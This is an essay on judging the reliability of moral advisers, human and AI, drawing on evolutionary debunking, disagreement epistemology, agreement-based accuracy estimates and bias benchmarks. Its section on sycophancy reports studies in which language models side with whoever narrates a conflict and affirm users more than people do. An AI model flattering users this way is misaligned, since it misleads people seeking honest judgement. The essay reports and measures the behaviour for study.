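Evolution is a harder cause to assess because it has influenced everyone. Sharon Street argues that it creates a dilemma for moral realists, who believe that moral truths are independent of what we value. People who cared for their children left more descendants than people who didn't, so natural selection probably shaped our values. If that process had no relation to independent moral truths, it would be an enormous coincidence if our values matched them. If realists say instead that seeing moral truths helped our ancestors survive, they are proposing a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. Caring for children would have produced more surviving children whether or not it was morally required. Street, a constructivist, concludes that moral truth depends on us, not that we lack moral knowledge.

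Koon states the argument more explicitly and compares the moral sense with eyesight. An animal that sees a predator where there is one can run away, so selection favoured eyes that represent the surroundings accurately. Scientists usually explain the moral sense by saying that it helped small groups of hunter-gatherers to cooperate. Koon claims that this explanation gives us a reason to think the moral sense is unreliable if moral realism is true, and that this reason defeats the justification of our moral beliefs unless some other, trustworthy faculty can confirm them.

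To make the conclusion seem less strange, Koon imagines aliens who feel strongly that nobody may enter certain forests. Visiting scientists discover that the forests once stood on radioactive thorium, which damaged eggs and sperm, so evolution favoured aliens who stayed out. The thorium has since decayed. Once the aliens learn this, it seems unreasonable for them to keep believing the forests are forbidden. A realist could answer that we can explain torture is wrong because it hurts, while the aliens can only say that the forests are forbidden. Koon would reply that the belief that pain is bad also comes from the moral sense.

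### Vavova's objection and Koon's answer

Katia Vavova objects that Street's argument can't succeed without moral assumptions, because we can't tell whether evolution led us towards or away from the moral truth without some idea of what that truth is. But if we may assume that pain is bad and survival is good, evolution seems to have led us roughly the right way.

Koon answers with another story, in which a physicist hands Pete a box that clicks now and then. The physicist says it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. Pete later learns that the box is a metronome its maker rejected because it couldn't keep time. He should stop trusting the clicks, although he still knows nothing about morphic resonance. According to Koon, this is because things made or selected for one function are useless for most others. The heart pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. So a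 faculty selected for cooperation probably can't detect independent moral facts either.

Koon rejects the obvious reply that morality and cooperation, unlike metronomes and mysterious fields, are closely connected. He argues that we know of the connection only through the moral sense, which is the faculty under suspicion. He illustrates the rule with Alex, whose colleague has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. Driving home, Alex seems to see three geese in a field and reasons that he can't be hallucinating, since he is really seeing geese. This is clearly a bad argument. Suppose an affected driver has a 90% chance of seeming to see geese on the way home, and an unaffected driver has a 5% chance of passing real ones. Seeming to see geese then raises the probability that the drug has affected Alex from 50% to about 95%.

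This rule, which Koon calls the independence requirement, also excludes the most popular reply from realists. David Enoch and others argue that evolution disposed us to think survival is good, and that survival is in fact good, so it is no coincidence that our moral beliefs are roughly right. The claim that survival is good comes from the moral sense, so Koon thinks it can't be used to defend that sense. He rejects for similar reasons the reply that we are more certain that torturing children is wrong than of any premise in a philosophical argument. Certainty doesn't show that a belief is reliable, since Alex may also be very certain about the geese.

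Koon admits that the independence requirement is the least secure part of his case. Thomas Kelly holds that we should weigh all our evidence, including evidence from a faculty whose reliability is in question. On his view, the strength of our conviction about torture is still some evidence. Others also dispute Koon's claim that nothing outside the moral sense can confirm it. Our ability to read is a by-product of our ability to process speech, not something natural selection gave us, but we can check it by writing a message and asking a friend to read it aloud. Naturalists such as David Brink would say that the effects of injustice provide a comparable check on moral beliefs.

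Even if Street and Koon are right, their argument doesn't help the hospital choose an adviser, because it counts equally against the doctor and the ethicist, who have the same evolutionary history.

For a language model, the history is easier to establish, because developers know they trained it to predict text and to write answers people prefer. Koon notes that his principle about origins also applies to instruments people design. By that principle, the model's training gives no assurance that its moral verdicts are true. But if human judgement is reliable, a person could check the model's verdicts against it.

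### Distracting stories

Shaw and colleagues tested influences that they expected almost everyone to consider irrelevant. They collected 60 "moral distractors", 30 short stories and 30 photographs, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. They put the stories before moral questions, sometimes linking the two with the word "Later", and compared the answers with those given to the questions alone.

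One set of questions came from MoralChoice, which offers two actions per scenario. In its 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly preferable, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver. The researchers scored a model by dividing the probability it gave to the action that follows a moral rule by the total it gave to both actions. A model that gives 72% to helping, 8% to walking on and the rest to invalid answers scores 0.9.

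The study's headline result comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in which unpleasant stories lowered this score by more than 30 percentage points on average, compared with no story. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the score by at most a little over 10 points in any of the four models tested. Most of the drop in Llama's score therefore came from having any story before the question, and even pleasant stories lowered it.

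A lower score doesn't always change the verdict. If the probability of helping falls from 95% to 65%, a model at temperature 0 will still choose to help every time.

The stories also affected how models judged other people. On 500 everyday situations, unpleasant stories made Qwen3 4B more likely to answer "It's wrong", by more than 20 points compared with no story and more than 15 points compared with a neutral one. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, showed no statistically significant change on these questions. The researchers tested the photographs on only two small models and found effects of less than two points.

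Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't consistently help, and in two models it made the effect larger. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that the user's experience with an untidy roommate might put them in a bad mood and influence their decision. It seems to have been predicting what the user would do rather than judging what they should do.

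The researchers left out extreme stories, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. A milder bad experience might also excuse them slightly, and the researchers concede that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual". But it would be hard to defend a model that abandons an injured stranger because of a bad smell earlier in the day.

### Siding with the person who asks

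Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the person asking. One way to measure it is to compare a model's responses with people's. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This gap might come from flattery, but it might also come from a difference in moral views, and the models' views could be better.

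*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) avoids this difficulty by presenting the same conflict to the model from each side. The paper takes 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had judged the narrator not at fault, and uses GPT-4o to retell each story from the other party's point of view. In one post, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the retelling, the mother asks whether it was wrong to take a much-needed night out. Unusual views about parenting might lead a model to side with the mother both times, but they wouldn't explain why it sided with whoever was asking.

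On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. If exactly one party was at fault in each conflict, at least 24% of the verdicts were false. But in some conflicts both parties or neither may be at fault, and a model that blamed neither would also clear both, because it could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault.

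The score also doesn't detect a bias towards blaming the narrator. A model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score of 0, although on the same assumption at least half its verdicts would be false.

It is unclear how much of the 48% is sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user would not seem to be part of the conflict. The rate should have fallen sharply if the models were mainly flattering the user, but it fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models may have accepted whichever side of the story they were given, though they may also have inferred that the user was the person described. Either explanation leads to much the same result for the dying woman's son, since the model receives only his account.

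Another weakness is that the retold stories can leave out important details. If the mother's version omits her promise to cook, a model could reasonably judge that she did nothing wrong. In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the retellings had this problem, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 points.

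Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of the pairs to four newer models through both the public chat websites and the API, which developers' programs use to send prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but only 43.0% on the website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website. Setting the temperature to 0 on the API didn't change the conclusion for DeepSeek, and repeated runs on the websites mostly agreed.

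Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may partly reflect the value that Chinese culture places on social harmony. But the same company runs both the API and the website, so culture alone can't explain why they differ. The websites' hidden instructions seem a more likely cause, though the study couldn't test this. A hospital that tests a model through the API and then sends the son to the website has tested a different process from the one he will use.

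### Swapping the people in a case

An identity-swap test changes who is involved and keeps everything else the same. For example, a dying woman might become a man, or her name might suggest a different ethnic group. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials of this kind on nine models, using four dilemmas in which the people differed in one or more legally protected attributes. They found statistically significant biases in every model. Open-source models showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups.

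A preference can be statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, and still be small. If the trials were divided equally, each model faced each dilemma 1,400 times, and even a 53–47 preference between two people would be significant over that many trials. The size of a preference matters more than its significance when choosing a model.

A preference can also show different things depending on the question. Suppose a model's verdicts are that a doctor may lie to a woman but may not lie to a man in the same situation. If sex is irrelevant, one of these verdicts is false. Now suppose the model must choose whether a man or an equally ill woman gets the last ventilator, and it always picks the woman. If the patients have equal claims, either choice is permissible on any one occasion, but the pattern is a fault because men never get a chance.

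Some protected attributes may be morally relevant. Hardly anyone would defend choosing who gets a ventilator by race alone. But some people think that a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to one than an 80-year-old, who has already had a long life, while others call this discrimination. A preference for marginalised groups might be a prejudice or a defensible attempt to make up for past disadvantage. Attributes like age therefore raise the same relevance problem as omissions.

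### Why passing every known test is weak evidence

Failing a bias test is usually stronger evidence about an adviser's reliability than passing one. Suppose half of all candidate advisers are reliable. A reliable adviser has a 95% chance of passing all the known tests, and an unreliable one has a 60% chance, because many causes of error are not among the known biases. Failing any test then lowers the probability that an adviser is reliable from 50% to 11%, while passing them all raises it only to 61%.

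The list of known biases is bound to be incomplete. Researchers who tested models only for biases known in humans would have missed the yes–no bias, since people don't seem to have it. A judge can also pass tests for bias without any moral understanding. If a program answered "wrong" to every question about whether an act is permissible, its answers wouldn't change with the order of the options, the distracting story or the identity of the patient.

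A bias that the testers share is even harder to find, because the testers decide which differences are irrelevant. If slave owners in 1800 had designed an identity-swap test, they would have expected verdicts to change with race, because they thought race affected whether one person could rightly own another. A judge who shared their prejudice would have passed, and one who condemned all slavery would have failed for ignoring what they saw as a relevant difference.

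Language models learn from human writing and ratings, and people choose the tests, so a bias that models share with people could easily go unnoticed. Singer thinks most people now have such a bias, because they give animals' suffering less weight than equal suffering in humans. If he is right, a model with the same bias could pass every test written by people who share it.

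## Agreement and disagreement among judges

Disagreement may reveal a bias that one judge can't notice and another doesn't share. Suppose the hospital asks a hundred doctors about the deathbed lie, and 60 call it permissible and 40 call it wrong. If the question has one right answer, at most 60% of the doctors are right.

The share of judges who are right can be no larger than the share who gave the most popular answer. Among the Israeli doctors who took a side on whether to tell a patient the full truth, 51% favoured telling, so at most 51% were right. This limit can be lower when there are more options. *The epistemology of moral disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) cites a survey in which 35% of tenured moral philosophers favoured deontology, which bases morality on duties. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, was favoured by 23%, virtue ethics by 12% and some other view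 by 30%. At most 35% of these philosophers had the right theory.

Over several questions, the limit is the average of the majority shares. Two judges who give opposite verdicts on 20% of yes-or-no cases must be wrong at least 10% of the time on average, like a single judge with a flip rate of 20%. If everyone agrees, the limit is 100%, which rules out no level of accuracy. Like the error bound for changed verdicts, the limit doesn't apply if moral verdicts can't be false, as standard expressivists hold.

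### McGrath's argument

A doctor who learns of the 60–40 split still has to decide what to think of her own verdict. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that people in this position often lack the moral knowledge they think they have. *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland 2019) sets out McGrath's argument, which starts with an example about a train. You think the train leaves at a quarter past the hour, and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past. If you know that Alice used an old timetable, you can dismiss her view. But if, as far as you can tell, you and Alice are equally likely to be mistaken, you don't know when the train leaves.

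McGrath applies the same reasoning to ethics:

1. If someone disagrees with you, and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are, you don't know that you are right.
2. On controversial moral questions, such as abortion or eating meat, we have no more reason to suspect our opponents of error than ourselves.
3. So our controversial moral beliefs aren't knowledge.

Cosker-Rowland adds that the reason must be independent of the disagreement. Otherwise you could dismiss Alice just by pointing to your own memory of the timetable.

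McGrath allows two exceptions, for beliefs that nearly everyone shares and for beliefs that the experts share, so we still know that there is an external world and that humans evolved. But she thinks we can't use the second exception to defend controversial moral beliefs. We can identify good weather forecasters by comparing their past forecasts with the weather, but nobody has an uncontroversial way to check who has been right about abortion.

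Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that McGrath's argument would also deprive us of knowledge that the earth is millions of years old. Some creationists regard their pastors as the experts on its age, and say that God planted the fossils to mislead us. Cosker-Rowland defends McGrath by adding another exception, for a view that explains the evidence as well as its rival does but assumes fewer kinds of thing. Geologists can explain the fossils without assuming a God who planted them. Few moral disputes have one side that is so clearly simpler, so this exception rarely helps in ethics.

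McGrath's conclusion is about knowledge, so the doctor's way of judging could still be reliable.

### Who counts as a peer?

The argument depends on treating opponents as epistemic peers. Cosker-Rowland defines a peer as someone who is as likely as you are to be right about the question. Other philosophers define peers as people with the same evidence and equal intelligence, reasoning skill and freedom from bias. A professional mathematician reasons about mathematics better than most of us, so she isn't our peer on the second definition, but on the first she is our peer about 4 × 12, because we are about as likely as she is to get it right. The first definition seems better, but if we use it, we have to compare people's reliability before we can learn anything from their disagreement.

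Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's verdict the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend independently judge a long series of races without ever learning who won. If you could be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, you would end up almost certain that you were the better judge. Yet you would have learned only that the two of you disagree, so this would be bootstrapping, like Roxanne's with her petrol gauge.

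However, Elga denies that this requires us to suspend judgement on everything controversial. He imagines Ann and Beth, friends from opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether humans have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable about it as she is. If Ann also sets aside her views on all the related questions, she has too little left to form any opinion of Beth's moral judgement.

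This may protect Ann's right to keep her belief, but it makes her peers much less useful as a check on it. If she counts people as peers because they agree with her on related questions, they will usually agree with her about abortion too, whether or not she is right.

Cosker-Rowland replies that opponents often agree about many other moral questions. Most people on both sides of the abortion debate condemn slavery and torturing people for fun, and people who agree on nearly every other moral question still argue about animals. In such cases it seems reasonable to treat an opponent as roughly a peer. Caligula is not a peer, even though he knows all the relevant facts, because knowing how much torture hurts isn't evidence that he is a good judge of whether to inflict it.

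A different reply is that many opponents are badly informed or biased. McGrath herself accepts that abolitionists could discount the views of people with money in the slave trade. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, argues that supporters of gender equality and same-sex marriage can claim similar advantages today. He thinks many of their opponents don't know relevant facts about sex and gender, refuse to consider that they might be wrong, or resist new moral ideas just because they are new. To avoid assuming that his own side reasons better, he counts something as an advantage only if most people would recognise it as one, and even those who lack it would probably agree on reflection. He also wants an explanation of why they haven't noticed they lack it.

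Sherman admits that many people on his own side are also biased or confused. His argument depends on which view prevails among people who are neither, and he judges this largely from his own impressions. Cosker-Rowland objects that many supporters of gender equality are dogmatic about it too. Distrusting views because they are traditional would also give egoists an undeserved advantage, since their views are not traditional.

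Factual mistakes are easier to deal with. Suppose 30 of the 60 doctors who permit the deathbed lie do so only because they wrongly believe that dying patients would rather not know. If we leave those 30 out, a majority condemns the lie, 40 to 30. The remaining 70 doctors still disagree, so at most 40 of them (57%) are right.

Sherman also points out that treating everyone as a peer doesn't always make us humble. He tentatively thinks that human cloning isn't inherently wrong, but a large majority of Americans in a 2014 Gallup poll thought it was. If he treated them all as peers, he would have to become highly confident that they were right.

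### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With only two judges, as in Elga's races, comparing verdicts can't show who is better. With a third, it sometimes can.

Suppose the ethicist, the doctor and the son's language model give yes-or-no verdicts on a long list of cases. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let their accuracies be a₁ and a₂, and suppose their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more or less likely. Their agreement rate is then

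A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

which we can rearrange as

(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 2A₁₂ − 1

The quantity 2a − 1 is a judge's margin over chance. It is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one who decides by coin toss and −1 for one who is always wrong. The right-hand side contains only the agreement rate, which a tester can measure without knowing which answers are correct.

Suppose the ethicist agrees with the doctor in 74% of cases and with the model in 66%, and the doctor agrees with the model in 62%. The products of each pair's margins are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the square of the ethicist's margin, which is 0.64. Her margin is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for the doctor and 70% for the model.

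But the ethicist's margin could also be −0.8, because the square of −0.8 is 0.64 too. The three accuracies would then be 10%, 20% and 30%, and the agreement rates would be the same. Whether the margin is positive or negative affects individual verdicts. If the ethicist condemns the deathbed lie while the other two permit it, and both answers start out equally likely, the chance that the lie is permissible is 51% with the positive margin and 49% with the negative one.

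In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the true answers. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes a method of this type for computer programs that sort items into categories. The tester starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each judge departs from them. She then uses these error rates to revise the answers, giving more weight to the better judges, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The method estimates each judge's error rates separately for each true answer, so it can allow for a judge who often permits wrong acts but seldom condemns permissible ones.

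*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) recovers judges' accuracies from how their answers vary together. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) uses agreement rates and relaxes some of the usual assumptions. Its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on two real-world data sets. A later paper with the same title (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical rules. For example, if the same act can't be both required and forbidden, judges who give those two verdicts can't both be right.

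These results show that the mathematics can work well in practice. But the researchers could confirm their estimates only by comparing them with the true answers, which someone testing moral verdicts doesn't have.

The tester also needs a lot of cases to get reliable estimates. With 100 cases, an agreement rate is typically off by about 5 points. If she happened to measure the agreement between the doctor and the model at 57% instead of 62%, she would calculate the ethicist's accuracy as 102%.

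Differences in difficulty between cases cause another error, which adding more cases won't remove. Suppose three judges are always right on easy cases and guess at random on hard ones, and half the cases are easy. Their true accuracy is 75%. Any two of them agree on all the easy cases and about half of the hard ones, or 75% overall. From that rate of agreement, the formula gives an accuracy of 85%.

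### Do moral judges beat chance?

To choose between the two solutions, the tester only has to assume that one of the judges does better than a coin toss. If the ethicist does, and the errors are independent, the doctor and the model must too, because each agrees with her more than half the time.

Killoren (2010), in *Moral intuitions, reliability and disagreement*, compares Jeb, who decides what to do by consulting his moral intuition, with Matt, who tosses a coin. Killoren doubts that psychologists could show Jeb to be no better than Matt just by finding out how intuition works. Whatever mechanism they found would produce verdicts that seem plausible to us, because it is the mechanism we use. But he adds that this plausibility is no evidence that the mechanism leads to the truth.

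On most questions, a judge is unlikely to do worse than a coin toss, but a shared prejudice can cause this. A tester who assumed that three slave owners did better than chance on questions about slavery would have given them excellent scores for agreeing with each other.

### When everyone follows the same source

The formula fails most seriously when the judges' verdicts have a common source. Suppose the ethicist, the doctor and the model all learned from the same textbook. The ethicist gives the textbook's answer 90% of the time, the doctor 80% and the model 70%. Whether one of them departs from the textbook doesn't depend on whether the others do or on whether the textbook is right. The table shows how accurate they are if the textbook is right in all, most, half or none of the cases.

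| Textbook right | Ethicist right | Doctor right | Model right | The three agreement rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 74%, 66%, 62% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 62% | 74%, 66%, 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 74%, 66%, 62% |
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 74%, 66%, 62% |

The agreement rates are the same in every row, so the tester will always calculate 90%, 80% and 70%. Those figures measure how faithfully each judge follows the textbook. Knowing that the judges beat chance doesn't solve the problem either, because they all do in the second row and the estimates are still too high.

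For moral judges, the common source could be a religion, a professional code, the text used to train AI models, or the evolutionary history that all humans share.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem explains why a large majority can seem persuasive. If independent judges are each right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. The majority's accuracy instead approaches 0% if each judge is right less than half the time.

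| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Elga accepts that if 99 people whom you count as peers have independently reached the opposite verdict, their verdicts should far outweigh yours. He notes, however, that the weight their verdicts deserve depends on how independently they were reached.

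A common source limits how accurate a majority can be. Suppose 101 doctors each follow the textbook 80% of the time, and the textbook is right 60% of the time. Each doctor is then right 56% of the time. The majority will almost always give the textbook's answer, so it will be right about 60% of the time, and adding more doctors won't improve that. If the doctors' errors were independent, the majority would be right about 89% of the time.

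People can also make the same mistake independently. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a puzzle about a game show with three doors, one of which hides a car. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch to the remaining door. As Cosker-Rowland recounts, professors and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote to tell her she was wrong. They made the tempting mistake of ignoring what the host knows, and so thought the two closed doors were now equally likely to hide the car. About 1,000 school experiments eventually showed that she was right. If people are similarly tempted into a shared mistake about a moral question, no experiment like this can correct them.

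### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A hospital might ask several chatbots its question and adopt the majority answer. How much this helps depends on whether the chatbots' mistakes are independent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reported that models' wrong answers were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) then tested this on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice questions with known answers.

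In one set of results, from 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another set, from 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and more accurate models also tended to, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

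Random guessing is a weak baseline, because good multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers. Any mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to err together. But neither tempting answers nor mistakes in the key would easily explain an overlap of 99.9%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests three causes: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture. However, some of this correlation would arise between any sensible forecasters. If two forecasters each give an unlikely event a 10% chance and it happens, both are far off in the same direction, even if they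 have nothing in common.

None of these questions was moral, but the suggested causes also apply to moral verdicts, so it would be unwise to treat five chatbots as five independent judges.

Using one model to mark another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues did this, each marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it gave them no credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

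### Making judges more independent

The easiest step is for the hospital to record each judge's verdict before the judges talk to each other, because discussion can correct factual mistakes but can also spread one confident colleague's error. The hospital should also avoid relying on one person's account of the case, such as the son's.

A verdict that someone has adopted from a colleague adds no new evidence, so the two should count as one judge. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* says there is nothing suspicious about asking a friend which charity saves the most lives, or asking a colleague to suggest a fair grade for a student who has annoyed you. But if a man slaps a colleague and his only defence is that a friend told him it was permissible, he seems to have gone wrong.

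The hospital should also look for judges who are unlikely to share the same errors, such as people from different professions or religious traditions. Such a group can be more reliable even if each judge is somewhat less accurate. Three judges who are each right 75% of the time and err independently will produce a correct majority 84% of the time, compared with 80% for three judges who are each right 80% of the time but always err together.

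The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that buying language models from different companies is not enough to avoid shared errors. The hospital would do better with models trained on different text and on the preferences of different raters, if it could find them. Raising the temperature would make the models agree less often, but only by adding random errors to the ones they share.

With four judges, a tester can partly check for independence. If their errors are independent, (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₃₄ − 1) should equal (2A₁₃ − 1)(2A₂₄ − 1), because each product contains all four judges' margins. Suppose every pair agrees 68% of the time, except that the first two judges, who had the same teacher, agree 90% of the time. The first product is then 0.29 and the second 0.13, so the tester knows that the errors aren't independent. But if all four had the same teacher and depart from her views independently,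 the products will match even if she was wrong about everything.

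## Checks against settled cases and experts

If the ethicist, the doctor and the son's model all learned from the same mistaken textbook, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the mistake. A tester needs answers from an independent source. Melting ice provides a known temperature for checking a thermometer, and testers hope settled cases can provide known answers for checking a moral judge. They test the judge on questions whose answers almost nobody disputes, such as whether to pull a drowning toddler out of a shallow pond, and then assume the judge will do about as well on disputed questions.

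### From easy cases to hard ones

Suppose the ethicist answers 50 randomly chosen settled cases and gets them all right. Someone who was wrong about 6% of such cases would have less than a 5% chance of doing this, so the hospital can be fairly confident that she is right about at least 94% of settled cases. But this result is evidence about her judgement on the deathbed lie only if success on easy cases predicts success on hard ones.

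Someone who judges settled cases well may not judge disputed ones well. A utilitarian and someone who thinks lying is always wrong would both save the toddler and condemn torturing people for fun, and they could each score 50 out of 50 on settled cases. But when they disagree on a yes-or-no case, only one of them is right, so their average accuracy on those cases is 50%, and we can't tell from their scores on settled cases which of them is better. We should expect both to do well on settled cases, because philosophers use these cases to test moral theories, and a theory that failed many of them would have few defenders.

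It also matters why a case is hard. The toddler case is easy because almost every consideration favours the same answer, whereas in the deathbed case honesty conflicts with sparing someone distress. A judge who notices the relevant considerations but weighs them badly will do well on the first type of case and badly on the second. Other cases are hard mainly because the facts are complicated. The premise is more plausible for these cases, since a judge with sound values may only need better information.

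The premise would gain support if the same process produced both kinds of verdict, as Sinhababu requires for truth-ratio induction. A tester could also use questions that people once disputed and have since settled. She would give the judge only the information available during the dispute and see whether it reached the answer that people now accept. If the judge is a language model, it would need to be trained only on text from before the dispute ended, because otherwise it might reproduce the outcome from its training data. The tester would also have to assume that the answer people now accept is correct.

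A study of language models shows that doing well on one type of moral question need not carry over to another. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes the study, in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered one questionnaire about abstract moral values and another about concrete cases. Each model was reasonably consistent within a questionnaire, but its abstract answers accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in its concrete ones, compared with 17% to 38% for people. These are old models, and neither questionnaire tested hard cases.

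### A test written in 1800

A tester in South Carolina in 1800 might write 100 questions whose answers seem obvious to every respectable person she knows. If 95 of her answers are true and five are false, including her answer that people may own slaves, a judge who is always right will score 95, while one who repeats respectable opinion will score 100. Anyone who hires the top scorer will therefore choose the judge who conforms over the one who is right.

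She could leave slavery out on the ground that some people already condemned it. Then an abolitionist and a slave owner might get the same score, and the test wouldn't help her choose between them. Whether a question counts as settled also depends on whom the tester asks. By 1860, more than half the people in South Carolina were enslaved, and few of them can have thought slavery was just. A survey that included them would have shown that slavery was in dispute.

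Settled cases helped people argue against slavery, but not as a way of scoring judges. In 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a petition reminding readers how much Europeans at sea feared being captured by Turkish ships and sold as slaves. Their readers already agreed that this would be wrong, so the Quakers asked how buying Africans was any better. A reader who condemned one and accepted the other had to find a morally relevant difference between them, and many people thought that race or religion was one. The Quaker meetings that received the petition took no action, and Quakers in Philadelphia didn't bar their members from owning slaves until 1776.

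### Calibrating an intuition

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that we shouldn't rely on philosophical intuitions until we have calibrated them, as scientists calibrate an instrument. To calibrate an instrument, we compare its readings with something we can find out in another way. For example, someone who doubts a telescope can look at a distant ship through it, then check what they saw when the ship docks. Cummins thought we could calibrate intuition only if we had another way to find out what is right, in which case we wouldn't need intuition.

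The reasoning in the first half of the dilemma is too hasty. A second method that works only for some moral questions would still be a useful check on the first, provided that the first method's success on those questions predicts its success on the rest. In the same way, people can test a telescope on ships and then use it to look at Jupiter.

The second half is harder to answer because no later event can settle a moral case the way the ship's docking settles a factual one. The toddler case counts as settled because nearly everyone has the same intuition about it, so marking the ethicist on it compares her intuition with other people's. Defenders of intuition can reply that sense perception faces the same circularity, but that doesn't help the hospital decide whose intuition is better. A score based on common intuitions also can't identify someone whose moral judgement is better than most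 people's.

### Who can recognise a moral expert?

The hospital could ask experts for the answers to hard cases, but it would first have to identify the experts. Michael Cholbi called this the credentials problem in 2007. People who need advice on a hard moral question usually can't tell whether the advice is correct. By contrast, a patient who knows nothing about surgery can find out how many of a surgeon's patients survived.

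Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, sets two conditions for the social role of moral expert. The person must know much more about right and wrong than most people do, and others must be justified in trusting her advice. Someone could meet the first condition but not the second if nobody had good reason to believe she knew more. Cholbi thinks basic moral knowledge is widespread, since nearly everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people. If so, settled cases mostly test common knowledge. They could disqualify an adviser who approves of cruelty, but they couldn't show that an ethicist knows more than a doctor.

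Cholbi also argues that a moral expert must know the correct or best moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, only a utilitarian can be a moral expert. The hospital would then have to settle the long-standing dispute over which theory is correct before it could appoint anyone. This requirement seems too strong. Cholbi notes that fluent speakers of a language need not be experts on its grammar, and an experienced nurse may likewise judge well without a moral theory.

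Sarah McGrath presents a related problem in *Skepticism about moral expertise as a puzzle for moral realism* (2011). Most of us believe a bridge is safe because an engineer says so, but it seems odd to believe eating meat is wrong only because a philosopher says so. If moral facts are independent of us, some people presumably know more of them than others, and deferring to those people ought to be as sensible as deferring to engineers. A realist can explain the difference with McGrath's earlier point that nobody has an uncontroversial way to check who is right about disputed moral questions.

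Another explanation is that we want people to understand why an act is wrong, not just to believe correctly that it is. Deferring to a philosopher about morality would then seem odd even if the philosopher had always been right. This may solve McGrath's puzzle about realism, but it doesn't help anyone identify a moral expert.

A more useful reply to both Cholbi and McGrath is that people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. A student may follow a proof that she could never have found. The son may not have considered whether his mother would want to say goodbye to her sister, but he'll see at once that it matters when the ethicist mentions it. After several such conversations he has some evidence that the ethicist is good at noticing what matters, but much less that she is good at weighing it, because he can't check her conclusion step by step as the student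 can check a proof.

### What a benchmark score means

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for measuring how well a system predicts basic human ethical judgements. ETHICS includes only items on which its annotators agreed, so its cases were settled among those annotators.

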